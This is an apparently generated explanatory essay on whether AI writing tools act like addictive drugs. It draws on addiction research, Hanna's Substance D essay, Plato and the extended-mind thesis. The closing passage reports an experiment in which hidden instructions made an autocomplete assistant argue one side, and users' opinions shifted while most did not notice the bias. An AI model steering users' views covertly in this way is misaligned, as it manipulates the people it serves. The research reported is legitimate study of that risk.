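# Do AI writing tools change thinking and choice as addictive drugs do, and is the effect intended?

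## What would it mean for a writing tool to act like an addictive drug?

AI writing tools are programs that draft, complete or rewrite text. Each runs on a language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. The simplest tools finish a sentence as the user types. The most general are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write a letter, a school essay or a legal memo on request. Some critics argue that these tools act like addictive drugs because they alter how people think and choose, leave them less able to manage alone, and keep them coming back. Some of these critics add that the developers intend these effects.

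If the critics are right, the problem affects many people. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily, including 4% who did so almost constantly. ChatGPT alone reached 44% of adults, up from 34% a year earlier, and 38% of employed adults used a chatbot for tasks at work. In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that it had passed one billion active users, CTV News reported. By December its figure for ChatGPT was 1.2 billion users a week, although a person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026).

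Only part of this use is writing. Writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages in figures that OpenAI published in 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that writing's share of all messages fell from 36% to 24% as people turned to the chatbot for information. Two-thirds of writing requests concerned text the user already had, according to the Entrepreneur article, so the most common kind of writing help is closer to editing than to ghostwriting.

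### Reliance, overreliance, dependence and addiction

Everyday speech and some research blur the differences between conditions such as over-reliance, dependence and addiction. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), for example, describes over-reliance as "excessive dependence" and treats addiction as one of its results. It is useful to keep the terms separate because good evidence for one condition is often poor evidence for another.

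Reliance is the use of a tool for part of a task, whether or not that is wise. A driver who follows a satnav through an unfamiliar city relies on it. Overreliance is relying on a tool more than its accuracy or the user's own interests justify, as when a driver follows a satnav down a farm track and into a ford.

Dependence means being unable, or feeling unable, to function normally without something. A person with type 1 diabetes depends on insulin completely, but nobody calls that an addiction. Dependence on coffee is milder, though many regular drinkers get a headache and cannot concentrate if they miss their morning cup. The DSM-5, the standard American psychiatric manual, describes a caffeine withdrawal syndrome. According to *Food Addiction in the Light of DSM-5*, the manual has no caffeine use disorder because the other symptoms of a drug problem do not apply.

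A person is addicted when they repeatedly fail to control a behaviour and continue it despite serious harm to themselves. For example, a gambler who returns to the casino after swearing it off four times and losing the family's savings there is addicted. People can be addicted to an activity rather than a drug, which psychologists call a behavioural addiction.

de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, draw similar lines for people who work with language models, and they look at what drives the use. Usefulness and routine drive dependence, and the user mostly keeps control. Misplaced trust drives overreliance, and the user thinks the trust justified. Craving or compulsion drives addiction. The remedies differ accordingly. A lawyer who files a chatbot's invented citations needs to learn how often it gets things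 wrong, which would do nothing for a person who knows that perfectly well and cannot stop.

Part of the confusion comes from psychiatry's own choice of terms. When psychiatrists revised their manual in the 1980s, they had to name the diagnosis either "addiction" or "dependence". According to Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, "dependence" won by a narrow vote because it carried less stigma. Clinicians objected that the word already had a pharmacological meaning, the body's adaptation to a substance, which can occur without compulsive drug-seeking. The DSM-5 dropped the label in 2013, but people outside the clinic still use the word in both senses.

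### How addictive drugs change choice

For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people first took a drug because it felt good and then, as its effects weakened, kept taking it to avoid the misery of stopping. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) list facts that this explanation doesn't account for well. People become addicted to nicotine, though it gives no great pleasure, and to cocaine, though it causes only weak withdrawal. People who have completed detoxification also often relapse months or years later.

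Robinson and Berridge, two psychologists who first published their rival theory in 1993, distinguish wanting from liking. Liking is the pleasure a person gets from having something. Wanting, in their technical sense, is the pull of the thing or a reminder of it, and a person need not be conscious of it. The two usually occur together but depend on different brain systems. In one group of experiments, researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the parts of rats' brains that deal with reward. The rats stopped wanting food and never again ate or drank of their own accord. But they still seemed to like sugar, because they made the same contented licking movements as other rats when an experimenter put a sweet solution into their mouths.

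On this theory, repeated doses with gaps between them sensitise a vulnerable person's dopamine system, so that it reacts increasingly strongly to the drug and to things the person has learned to associate with it, such as a lighter, a street corner or a vivid memory. The person comes to want the drug more while liking it the same or less. The change can last for years after the final dose, which would explain the late relapses. Craving also follows its cues closely. For example, flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to have a cigarette.

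Evidence from people also supports the split between wanting and liking. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it remained high and steady. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of the drug or another for salt water. They reported that both were worthless and often insisted that they were trying the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

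Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory here, and other neuroscientists explain addiction differently. Some still see it mainly as an escape from distress, while others stress habit or damage to the frontal parts of the brain that restrain impulses. Robinson and Berridge allow that distress and weakened restraint both contribute, and argue that sensitised wanting produces the urge that people have to restrain.

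Exposure alone is not enough to cause this. By their figures, between 25% and 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and under 4% of patients who receive opioids for pain go on to problematic use. So a writing tool could resemble an addictive drug and still leave most of its users unharmed.

If a writing tool caused something like learned craving, a blank page or an unanswered email would trigger an urge to open the chatbot, and that urge would grow even though the user's satisfaction with the results did not. Opening it more often because the drafts have improved would not be a sign of such craving.

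Most people associate addiction with tolerance, which is needing more of a drug to get the same effect, and withdrawal, which is the distress or impairment that follows when a dependent person stops. Opponent-process theory, a formal version of the older explanation, explains both with one mechanism. Each dose sets off a pleasant process and then an unpleasant one that pulls the person's mood back towards its baseline. With repetition, the unpleasant process grows stronger and lasts longer while the pleasant one stays the same, so the person gets less pleasure from the same dose and feels worse without it.

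Withdrawal and tolerance can both keep a person using a drug. But withdrawal fades within days or weeks, and Robinson and Berridge conclude that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for compulsive use. Tolerance is also hard to apply to a writing tool. Someone who first uses the tool to check spelling and later has it write whole reports has increased the dose, but people give any tool more to do as they get better at using it.

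### The pull of the immediate

Drug problems also go with a steeper preference for rewards that come soon. Almost everyone values a reward less the longer they must wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. A common description is the formula of the psychologist James Mazur, which *Decomposing decision mechanisms in female substance use disorder* applies to people with and without drug problems:

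V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay before it arrives, and V is its value to the person now. The discount rate k differs from person to person, and a higher k means the reward loses value faster with delay.

Suppose k is 0.2 per day, and a person can have 50 now or 100 in ten days. The 50 is worth 50 because there is no delay. The 100 is worth 100/(1 + 0.2 × 10), which is 100/3, or about 33, so the person takes the 50.

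If the same choice is moved twenty days further off, so that the 50 arrives in twenty days and the 100 in thirty, the smaller reward is worth 50/5, or 10, and the larger 100/7, or about 14. The person prefers to wait, and may sincerely plan to. As the date approaches, both values rise, but the value of the nearer reward rises faster. Five days before the 50 is due, both are worth 25, and after that the smaller reward is worth more. The preference reverses even though the rewards are the same and the person has learned nothing new. With any k below 0.1, the person would have preferred the larger reward throughout. The reversal also could not happen to someone for whom value falls by a fixed percentage with each day of delay, because the ratio between the two values would be the same at every distance.

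This describes precisely how people abandon a resolution when the time comes to act on it. It fits smokers who plan to quit on Monday and students who decide in September to write their own essays because they want the skill. The night before the deadline, a student can get a finished draft in half a minute, while the skill is still months away. Giving in is ordinary weakness, but it may count as addiction if it keeps happening despite the person's repeated efforts to resist and does serious damage.

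Studies fairly consistently find that people with drug problems discount future rewards more steeply, but the size of the effect varies. *The Predictive Value of Impulsivity and Risk-Taking Measures for Substance Use* describes two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones), both of which found a small overall link. The more recent one found a stronger link where researchers had measured how severe people's problems were than where they had measured how much or how often people used. Similarly, *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* describes the effects as large in people with a clinical diagnosis. In *Decomposing decision mechanisms*, however, the women with drug problems discounted future gains hardly more than the comparison group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

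It is harder to tell whether impatience is a cause or an effect of addiction. In *Impulsive decision-making predicts the course of substance-related and addictive disorders*, people who discounted more steeply at the outset tended to have more symptoms of a substance disorder a year later, though the effect was small. Some of the impatience therefore came before the worsening and cannot be its result. Impatience is also not specific to drug use. Weinsztok, Brassard and colleagues (2021), in *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions*, describe steep discounting as common across a range of psychiatric disorders. A finding that heavy chatbot users are impatient would therefore be weak evidence that chatbots act like an addictive drug, since impatient people may be more likely to take up chatbots in the first place.

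### How clinicians diagnose addiction

The DSM-5 uses the term "substance use disorder" instead of "addiction" for drug problems. *Workplace Supported Recovery from Substance Use Disorders* sorts the eleven DSM-5 criteria into four kinds.

| Kind | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Taking more, or for longer, than one meant to; trying and failing to cut down |
| Physical symptoms | Tolerance; withdrawal; craving |
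| Forsaken activities | Spending a great deal of time on getting, using or recovering from the substance; giving up work, social life or pastimes |
| Problems related to use | Failing in duties at work, school or home; carrying on despite social problems; carrying on despite a physical or psychological problem; using in dangerous situations |

A diagnosis requires meeting at least two of the eleven criteria within twelve months, according to *Genetics of substance use disorders*. Meeting two or three counts as mild, four or five as moderate, and six or more as severe.

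Two out of eleven criteria is a low bar. A person with tolerance and craving would meet it even if they had never tried to stop and had come to no harm. For that reason many clinicians and researchers keep the word "addiction" for the severe end of the scale, and the criteria support that choice. The severe end requires six criteria, and physical symptoms and abandoned activities supply only five, so nobody reaches it without either losing control of their use or getting into trouble through it. According to the manual, as quoted in *Kratom safety and toxicology in the public health context*, the essential feature is that the person "continues using the substance despite significant substance-related problems".

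Diagnostic manuals recognized addictions to activities later than addictions to drugs. The DSM-5 grouped gambling disorder with the drug disorders in 2013, and in 2019 the World Health Organization included gambling and gaming in the addictions section of its own classification. The DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder only provisionally, as a condition that needs more research. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* states that the diagnosis requires meeting five of nine proposed criteria within a year. Neither manual lists an addiction to chatbots or writing tools.

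Researchers who propose new behavioural addictions have often taken the criteria for drug addiction and replaced the drug with the behaviour. This makes it easy to mistake enthusiasm for addiction, since keen cyclists also think about cycling a great deal and want to do more of it. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* provides some data to support this objection, reporting that preoccupation (salience) and escalating use (tolerance) are poor signs of a problem.

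Others have proposed stricter conditions. *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming* reproduces the "open definition" of behavioural addiction, which requires a repeated behaviour that causes significant, "functionally impairing" harm or distress, that the person does not reduce, and that persists over a significant period. *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* gives four exclusions that go with such a definition. A behaviour does not count if an underlying disorder explains it, if the person wilfully chooses it, if it is intense and takes time from other things but does not impair the person, or if it is a way of coping.

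The exclusion for intense but harmless activity seems right. Using chatbots almost constantly, as 4% of Americans do, does not by itself make someone addicted, and *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction* likewise reports warnings that the frequency or amount of use is not sufficient. The exclusion for coping is more doubtful. Many people drink to cope and some of them become alcoholics, so clinicians who applied the same rule to alcohol would turn away many of their patients.

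### Do addicts still choose?

The exclusion for wilful choice raises the question of whether addicts lose control, which scholars have long disputed. Diagnosis relies heavily on loss of control.

The psychologist Gene Heyman argued in a 2009 book that addiction is a disorder of choice. He drew on large US surveys, which found that most people who had once been dependent on illegal drugs had stopped, commonly by their thirties and usually without treatment. They stopped for ordinary reasons such as money, family and the law, and Heyman argued that reasons like these would not stop a true compulsion. He explained self-destructive use by whether people consider their options one day at a time or over a longer period. Taking the drug can be the better choice on any given day, even though the harm is clear when many days are considered together.

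The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy had gone further in their 1988 theory of rational addiction, which counts a good as addictive if having consumed more of it in the past makes a person want more of it now. A rational smoker anticipates this effect, and so will cut down today if cigarettes are going to cost more next year. The model is good at explaining why addicts respond to prices. It is weaker at explaining what is wrong with addiction, because it assumes that a person's preferences stay consistent over time, which rules out the reversal in the discounting example. Its definition of addiction is also extremely broad. Becker and Murphy applied it to music and religion, and it would easily cover a writing tool that becomes more useful with practice.

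Robinson and Berridge agree with this side that addicts are not compelled in the way Aristotle described, like a man carried off by the wind. Addicts sometimes resist, they respond to threats and rewards, and they often choose when to take the drug. Robinson and Berridge propose instead a "motivational compulsion", an urge so strong that it acts by distorting choice. They compare it to starvation. A starving person can refuse food once, or several times, but few could refuse it at every opportunity for months, and a single lapse may be enough to make a recovering addict relapse.

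They also accept that many young users quit by their thirties or forties, and suggest that many of these people never became strongly sensitised. This explanation would be circular if failure to quit were the only sign of sensitisation, but it has some independent support, because strong brain reactions to drug cues may predict who will relapse. That evidence is not yet firm enough to convince anyone who reads the surveys as Heyman does.

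In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who wants the drug and also wants to refrain. This addict wants the desire to refrain to determine what he or she does, but it does not. Frankfurt's willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. The unwilling addict has lost the power to act on the desire he or she endorses, which is a loss of control whether or not the craving was strictly irresistible.

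This helps explain the exclusion for wilful choice. If "wilful" only meant "chosen", and Heyman were right, the rule would exclude every addict. The rule makes more sense if it applies to people who stand by what they do, like a violinist who practises to the point of injury and would do it again. The willing addict is still a problem for any definition based on failed attempts to stop, because someone who never tries to stop never fails. Clinicians would have to recognise such a case by the harm it does.

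### Three tests for a writing tool

To be fully comparable to an addictive drug, a writing tool would have to change its users' judgement, leave them impaired without it, and make them lose control over their use of it. Each effect needs its own kind of evidence.

Changed judgement means that the tool makes users think or weigh their options differently. An experimenter can look for this in an afternoon by giving the tool to a random half of a group and comparing what the two halves write and decide.

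Taking the tool away shows whether it has impaired its users. Writers who merely return to their old speed when they lose their chatbot have lost a benefit, like a short-sighted person without spectacles, who sees as badly as before getting them. A heavy drinker in withdrawal is in a worse state than before the drinking began. The tool starts to resemble a drug only if writers who lose it write worse than they did before they had it, or worse than similar people who never had it.

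Loss of control is the hardest to observe because researchers can't see it in a single session. They would have to follow users for months and find people who had repeatedly tried and failed to cut down, and who were suffering serious harm as a result.

Loss of control separates drug addiction from the many harmless things that also change judgement and leave people struggling when they are gone. Coffee alters attention and mood, and going without it brings a headache. People who have navigated by phone for ten years choose different routes from the ones they used to take, and many would get lost without it. An apprenticeship under a good editor changes how a writer thinks, and the first months of working alone can be miserable. Sun and colleagues take a similar position from a psychiatric perspective, arguing that no clinically recognised addiction consists of functional dependence alone.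 They think emotional attachment to a chatbot has more addictive potential than using it as a tool, which would make drafting reports less likely to lead to addiction than late-night conversation.

A writing tool could harm its users even if it left them in full control. It might lead them to make worse decisions, or cause deskilling, the gradual loss of an ability through lack of practice. Both harms would be serious, and proving them would not require showing that the tool acts like an addictive drug.

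Whether developers intend any of this is a separate question, since a company can try to make users dependent and fail, or cause addiction without meaning to. For example, some drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate the brain's dopamine receptors directly, and Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients on them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes turn into compulsive gambling, shopping or sex. The drugs were meant to treat the disease, but doctors who kept prescribing them after learning about the gambling accepted it as a risk, so they foresaw the effect even though it wasn't the goal.

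## What is the argument that ChatGPT is like a drug?

In his essay *Addicted to Chatbots: ChatGPT as Substance D* (2023), the philosopher Robert Hanna compares ChatGPT to a fictional drug and OpenAI to New-Path, the company that makes it. Both come from Philip K. Dick's 1977 novel *A Scanner Darkly*, in which a fifth of the population is addicted to Substance D. The drug causes hallucinations and lasting damage to the mind, and New-Path treats people for addiction to it while secretly producing it.

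### Hanna's argument

Hanna thinks that creativity comes only from doing the tiring work of thinking and writing, so people are wrong when they are tempted to believe that handing this work to ChatGPT would free them to be creative and productive. He compares someone who hands it over to someone who takes a mood-altering drug to feel happy instead of doing what would make them happy. The drug user is miserable once the drug wears off, and he says the chatbot user is "desperately cognitively impaired" after logging out.

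The argument has seven steps. Hanna leaves the sixth unstated, but he needs it to reach the conclusion.

1. A person really thinks and writes only by doing the work personally, through conscious effort.
2. Someone who hands that work to ChatGPT has only the illusion of having thought and written.
3. Without ChatGPT, this person finds that they can no longer think or write properly.
4. The more they use ChatGPT, the worse this impairment becomes.
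5. The impairment drives them to use ChatGPT more, because they still have work to finish on time.
6. Anything that gives people the illusion of something good, impairs them when they go without it and drives them back to it is like an addictive drug.
7. So ChatGPT is like an addictive drug.

Steps 1 and 6 are conceptual claims about what counts as thinking and what counts as being like a drug, so no experiment could settle them. Steps 3, 4 and 5 are empirical claims about what happens to users. Step 2 is partly conceptual and partly empirical. Whether a student who submits a chatbot's essay has written anything depends on what "written" means, but researchers could survey such students to find out whether they feel that they wrote it.

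Hanna treats his conceptual claims as if they supported his empirical ones, but they don't. Even if he is right about what real writing is, people might have ChatGPT write half their letters and still write the other half as well as they always did. Since he thinks the damage deepens with use, he has to show that users write worse without the tool than they did before they started using it.

The loop in step 5 might exist without being an addiction. Someone who drives everywhere gets unfit, finds walking harder and so drives more. This would meet Becker and Murphy's broad definition of an addictive good, but few clinicians would treat it as an addiction. Hanna's user goes back to ChatGPT because of a deadline. On holiday, with nothing to write, the user would have no reason to open it, whereas a smoker would still pack cigarettes. The user's behavior would look much more like addiction if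 they had repeatedly resolved to write unaided, failed each time, and lost a degree or a job as a result.

Nor do illusions make a drug addictive. LSD produces vivid ones and seldom causes addiction, while nicotine produces none and often does.

### The evidence in the essay

Hanna offers two pieces of evidence that ChatGPT is addictive. He says people have "informally widely noted" it, but gives no source. He also cites an interview study from before ChatGPT's release, which he describes as good evidence that chatbots in general are highly addictive in the way drugs are.

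For *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*, Xie and Pentina interviewed 14 users of Replika, a companion app where people name a chatbot, choose its face and talk to it as a friend or partner. They recruited 12 of the 14 by messaging 42 people who had recently posted more than once in a Replika forum. Nine of the 14 felt some attachment to their chatbot, and four of those described themselves as deeply attached or even addicted. Xie and Pentina judged that one user showed signs of addiction, and he admitted that his time with the chatbot was harming the rest of his life.

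Xie and Pentina call this a pilot study and say that the sample is too small to represent Replika's users fully. People who post about an app also probably like it more than most users do. Many of the users had turned to Replika because they were lonely, especially during the pandemic, a motive that has little to do with drafting reports. One, who seems to have used the chatbot as a substitute for company, lost interest when social distancing rules relaxed and found it annoying compared with real people.

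Replika ran on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, so its technology was related to ChatGPT's. But Xie and Pentina did not measure how well anyone could think or write. Their study slightly supports the idea that a companion chatbot can cause something like addiction in some people, but it does not support Hanna's claims about impairment.

When Hanna wrote, ChatGPT was too new for anyone to have followed its users for years, so his evidence is understandably thin, but he is more confident than it justifies. He proposes a government ban on chatbots or, as an easier option, a return to handwritten work in class along with changes to academic careers. Handwritten work makes sense if students are merely getting too little practice, and a teacher could adopt it without accepting the comparison to drugs. A ban would need much stronger grounds.

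### Plato's pharmakon

The oldest version of the argument is about writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which Theuth, an Egyptian god who invented letters, promises King Thamus that writing will be "an elixir of memory and wisdom".

In Plato's dialogue, Thamus replies that writing will do the opposite. People who trust in written marks will stop practising their memory and become forgetful. "You have invented an elixir not of memory, but of reminding," he tells Theuth. He says pupils will read many things without a teacher and gain only "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom".

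The Greek word translated here as "elixir" is *pharmakon*, which could mean a remedy or a poison, as well as a charm, a cosmetic or a painter's pigment. Another translation of Plato uses "potion".

Like Hanna, Thamus claims that people lose an ability when they stop using it, and that they mistake what they get in exchange for the real thing. He does not claim that writing creates a craving or that readers can't stop. The passage is about lost skill and false confidence, although the word *pharmakon* can make it look like an ancient theory of addiction.

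Socrates then complains that written words seem intelligent, but if you question them "they always say only one and the same thing". A chatbot, however, answers questions, and may answer the same one differently the second time. Socrates might have welcomed that, or thought it made the appearance of wisdom harder to see through.

When ChatGPT was about two weeks old, The Japan Times (2022) asked whether Plato would criticise it as he did writing. Socrates allows that writing is useful for reminding people of what they already know. Fortune (2026) similarly allows that AI can help someone with knowledge and judgement to organise, test and revise ideas.

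*Plato's Pharmacy* (1968), a long essay by the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, centers on the word *pharmakon*, which can mean either "remedy" or "poison." A translator who has Theuth offer a "remedy" hides the other meaning. Derrida argued that neither meaning can be fixed as the right one. As Fortune explains his point, a tool that preserves and extends thought can also displace the ability it is supposed to support.

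Derrida rejected Thamus's clean division between living memory inside the mind and dead marks outside it. He argued that remembering something absent already requires a sign that stands in for it, so there was never a pure inner memory for writing to corrupt.

In a later interview, which Gough (2008) discusses in *Derrida and drugs*, Derrida said that nothing in nature defines a drug, though there may be natural poisons. On this view, calling a substance a drug is partly a judgment about how people use it, and calling ChatGPT a drug partly expresses disapproval. That seems right about the word "drug" but less so about addiction, since cocaine acts on the dopamine system whatever a society thinks of it.

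Bernard Stiegler, who studied under Derrida, applied the idea to technology in general. He thought Socrates had described what is now an everyday experience, in which people store their knowledge outside themselves and then lose it. He used "grammatisation" to mean breaking a continuous activity into separate pieces that people can store and repeat. Writing does this to speech, and a factory machine does it to the movements of a skilled worker, who may then lose the skill. Stiegler saw technology as both poison and remedy, and he did not conclude that people should give up their tools. An essay in Electronic Book Review takes the same view of technology and argues that criticising a new one is therefore necessary and not automatically reactionary.

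Derrida and Stiegler support Hanna's argument less than they might seem to, because if every aid to memory is a *pharmakon*, the term applies to the alphabet and shopping lists as well as to ChatGPT.

### The objection from ordinary tools

Hanna's argument works almost as well for a pocket calculator. A person does long division only by working through it, and someone who presses the keys just gets an answer. Many adults could not divide 4,369 by 17 without a calculator. The longer they have relied on one, the worse they are at division, so they use it again. Yet nobody thinks a calculator is like heroin. The argument most likely goes wrong in step 6, which sets too low a standard for being like an addictive drug because it leaves out the repeated failure to stop and the serious harm.

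Writing is an even better example, because Thamus may well have been right about memory. People have long used tools to think, and *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* lists writing, diagrams, notebooks and calculators among those that have helped them remember, compare and decide. Some tools of this kind have drawbacks. *Mindware* cites research on how search engines affect memory and on the harmful effects of habitual GPS use. Most people still think such tools are worth using.

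It is a mistake to conclude, as a lazier form of the objection does, that the fuss about chatbots must be wrong because people once made the same fuss about writing. Plato anticipated this way of dodging an argument. When Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up stories about Egypt, Socrates replies that Phaedrus should consider only whether the words are true. The fuss about writing was also not obviously wrong. The people who now judge that writing was worth the loss can all read, and few of them have ever had the kind of trained memory that it replaced.

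### The extended mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers take the defence of tools further in *The Extended Mind* (1998), arguing that an aid outside the head can be part of a person's thinking, not just something the person consults.

Their first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in the head but about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players often rotate shapes on the screen to see whether they will fit. If a brain implant did the rotating, it would seem natural to call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

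Clark and Chalmers then make a similar argument about beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga believed it before she called it to mind. The philosopher Brie Gertler illustrates the earlier claim, about processes, with a calculator that its owner always keeps clipped on. She regards the claim about beliefs as more contentious.

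If Clark and Chalmers are right, Hanna's argument has two problems. First, people who write with a reliable tool need not be under any illusion about thinking, because the tool may be part of how they think. Second, doing worse without the tool would not be a sign that it had harmed or addicted them. Clark and Chalmers expect performance to drop when someone removes the external part of a system, "just as it would if we removed part of its brain".

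However, a chatbot does not fit the example of Otto's notebook very well. Clark and Chalmers list four features of his case. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information, he automatically accepts what he finds, and the information is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary.

A heavy ChatGPT user might meet the first three conditions, but a newly generated paragraph cannot meet the fourth, because the user has never seen it before. The fourth condition makes the third reasonably safe. Otto can trust his notebook without checking it because he wrote the entries himself. Someone who accepts a chatbot's claims just as automatically is overrelying on it, even if the chatbot has become part of that person's mind.

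Otto's notebook also stays as he left it. Clark and Chalmers ask, without answering, whether he would believe information that somebody else had slipped into it. But a company can change a chatbot overnight for everyone who uses it. One of Xie and Pentina's interviewees complained of "post-update blues" after the developers altered Replika.

ChatGPT may be better compared to another person than to a notebook. Clark and Chalmers accept that a spouse, a secretary or a collaborator could be part of someone's mind, given enough trust and easy access. A good collaborator can improve someone's thinking, but some people let their collaborators do all their thinking for them.

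### What a text generator can replace

The best reply to the comparison with calculators is that a calculator replaces one operation, while a text generator can replace the work of forming a view. People who add up their bills on a calculator have already decided what they want to know, and only one total is correct. There is no single correct way to answer an essay question or write a difficult letter, and much of the work is deciding what to say.

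Suppose a resident is annoyed about a planned car park and asks a chatbot for a letter of objection. The chatbot writes three polished paragraphs about road safety, drainage and the loss of trees. The resident hadn't thought about any of these issues but finds the paragraphs convincing and signs. When a councillor at the public meeting asks which objection matters most, the resident has no idea, having signed a letter whose position nobody worked out.

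*Human-Centered AI Metacognition* similarly distinguishes older digital tools, which mainly retrieved information or helped with calculation, from systems that also generate text, explain and reason. People may accept these systems' output without checking it properly because it is fluent and sounds plausible. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for work that people produce with such systems, because it falls between intended creation, which a person directs from within, and extended creation, which draws on processes outside the body. The resident's letter fits this description because the resident wanted to object and the chatbot supplied the reasons.

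One of Clark and Chalmers's own examples, a philosopher who thinks best by writing and develops her ideas as she goes, supports Hanna's argument. If writing is part of her thinking, handing over the writing would mean giving up some of the thinking. The newsletter essay *Re-sourcing the Mind* makes the same point, calling the labour of putting things into words "itself generative". Its author had planned a brief post, but it grew during the writing.

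This reply is strongest when someone asks for a whole text on a subject they have not thought about. Most requests for writing help are about text the user already has, and a person who asks ChatGPT to shorten a finished letter has usually decided what to say. Powerful people have also long employed others to write for them, and a good speechwriter finds out what the politician thinks before starting. But when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it admitted, in a passage Hanna quotes, that its models usually guessed what the user meant when ideally they would have asked. A user can tell the chatbot to ask questions first, but someone in a hurry probably won't bother.

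Hanna has a good answer to the calculator comparison, but it supports a different conclusion from his own. It gives reason to fear poor judgement and lost skill rather than addiction, because a person could let ChatGPT form all their opinions without ever craving it.

### Dependence that a person would endorse

People might depend on a writing tool and be content with that, even after thinking about it carefully. A dyslexic solicitor, for example, might run every letter through one. She knows she would struggle badly without it, and she would make the same choice again. It is hard to say how the dependence has harmed her. She should have a plan in case the tool disappears, but being exposed to that risk is different from having already been harmed.

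Her approval can't be the only test, though. Frankfurt's willing addict is also glad to take the drug, and so isn't fighting their own desires, but the drug may still be killing them.

Users' opinions of their own ChatGPT use also count for less if ChatGPT has changed how they judge things, because they form those opinions with the changed judgement. Hanna could add that they overestimate how much thinking they still do. A drinker's opinion of drinking is more reliable after a month without alcohol than while drunk. Similarly, it would be fairer to ask people about ChatGPT before they start using it, or after several weeks without it, when they have seen how they write alone.

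People who never had the ability to write unaided are a harder case. Unlike a novelist who has written ten books without a chatbot, a fourteen-year-old who has never written an essay alone doesn't know what they give up by using one. John Stuart Mill held that the best judge between two pleasures is someone who has experienced both, and by that standard the fourteen-year-old is not yet qualified to approve of giving it up.

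Some philosophers would say that even fully informed approval doesn't settle the matter. The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) draws on Aristotle, Kant, Mill and the contemporary philosopher Motsamai Molefe for the view that people have a duty to develop their faculties, including reason, imagination and empathy. Kant discussed a man who neglects a useful talent because he would rather enjoy himself. Kant thought this was wrong even though the man is happy with his choice.

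But nobody can develop every talent, and Kant left people some freedom to choose which ones to develop. A duty to develop one's talents would forbid someone to give up reasoning, but it would hardly forbid them to let a chatbot write an appeal against a parking fine. The Cape Town essay gives an example that falls in between, an email to a colleague who has been hurtful. Choosing the words means deciding whether to retaliate, make peace or demand justice, and imagining how the colleague will react. Someone who always has a chatbot write such emails may get out of practice at empathy as well as at writing.

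If an adult can already do the work, has tried going without the tool and still prefers to depend on it, the dependence itself probably doesn't harm that person. It may still become a problem for other people. For example, if every lawyer in a firm gladly stopped drafting contracts, even for good reasons, the firm might eventually have nobody who could spot a bad one.

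## Do AI writing tools change what people think and decide?

The hypothetical resident who signed a chatbot's letter about the car park adopted the letter's opinions on drainage. To test whether real people do this, researchers have asked some people to write with an AI tool and others to write alone, then asked both groups for their opinions.

### Opinions that arrive by autocomplete

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested continuations whenever they paused, which they could accept by pressing tab. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in the other that it is bad.

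Independent judges then labelled the opinion in every sentence. Compared with people writing alone, writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the hostile assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Laziness doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, although people who earn a fixed fee for an online task have a reason to accept suggestions and finish quickly. The writers produced 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Those who spent four to six minutes on the post, which is plenty for five sentences, still leaned towards the assistant's side, though less than those who rushed.

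A survey afterwards gave better evidence that people had changed their minds. Of those who wrote alone, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who used the favourable assistant. The hostile assistant moved opinion about as far in the other direction. Each shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call small, but the task took only about six minutes.

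Few people noticed the bias. Among people whose views already matched the assistant's suggestions, 10% noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced. Among those whose views differed, only 30% noticed, and more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

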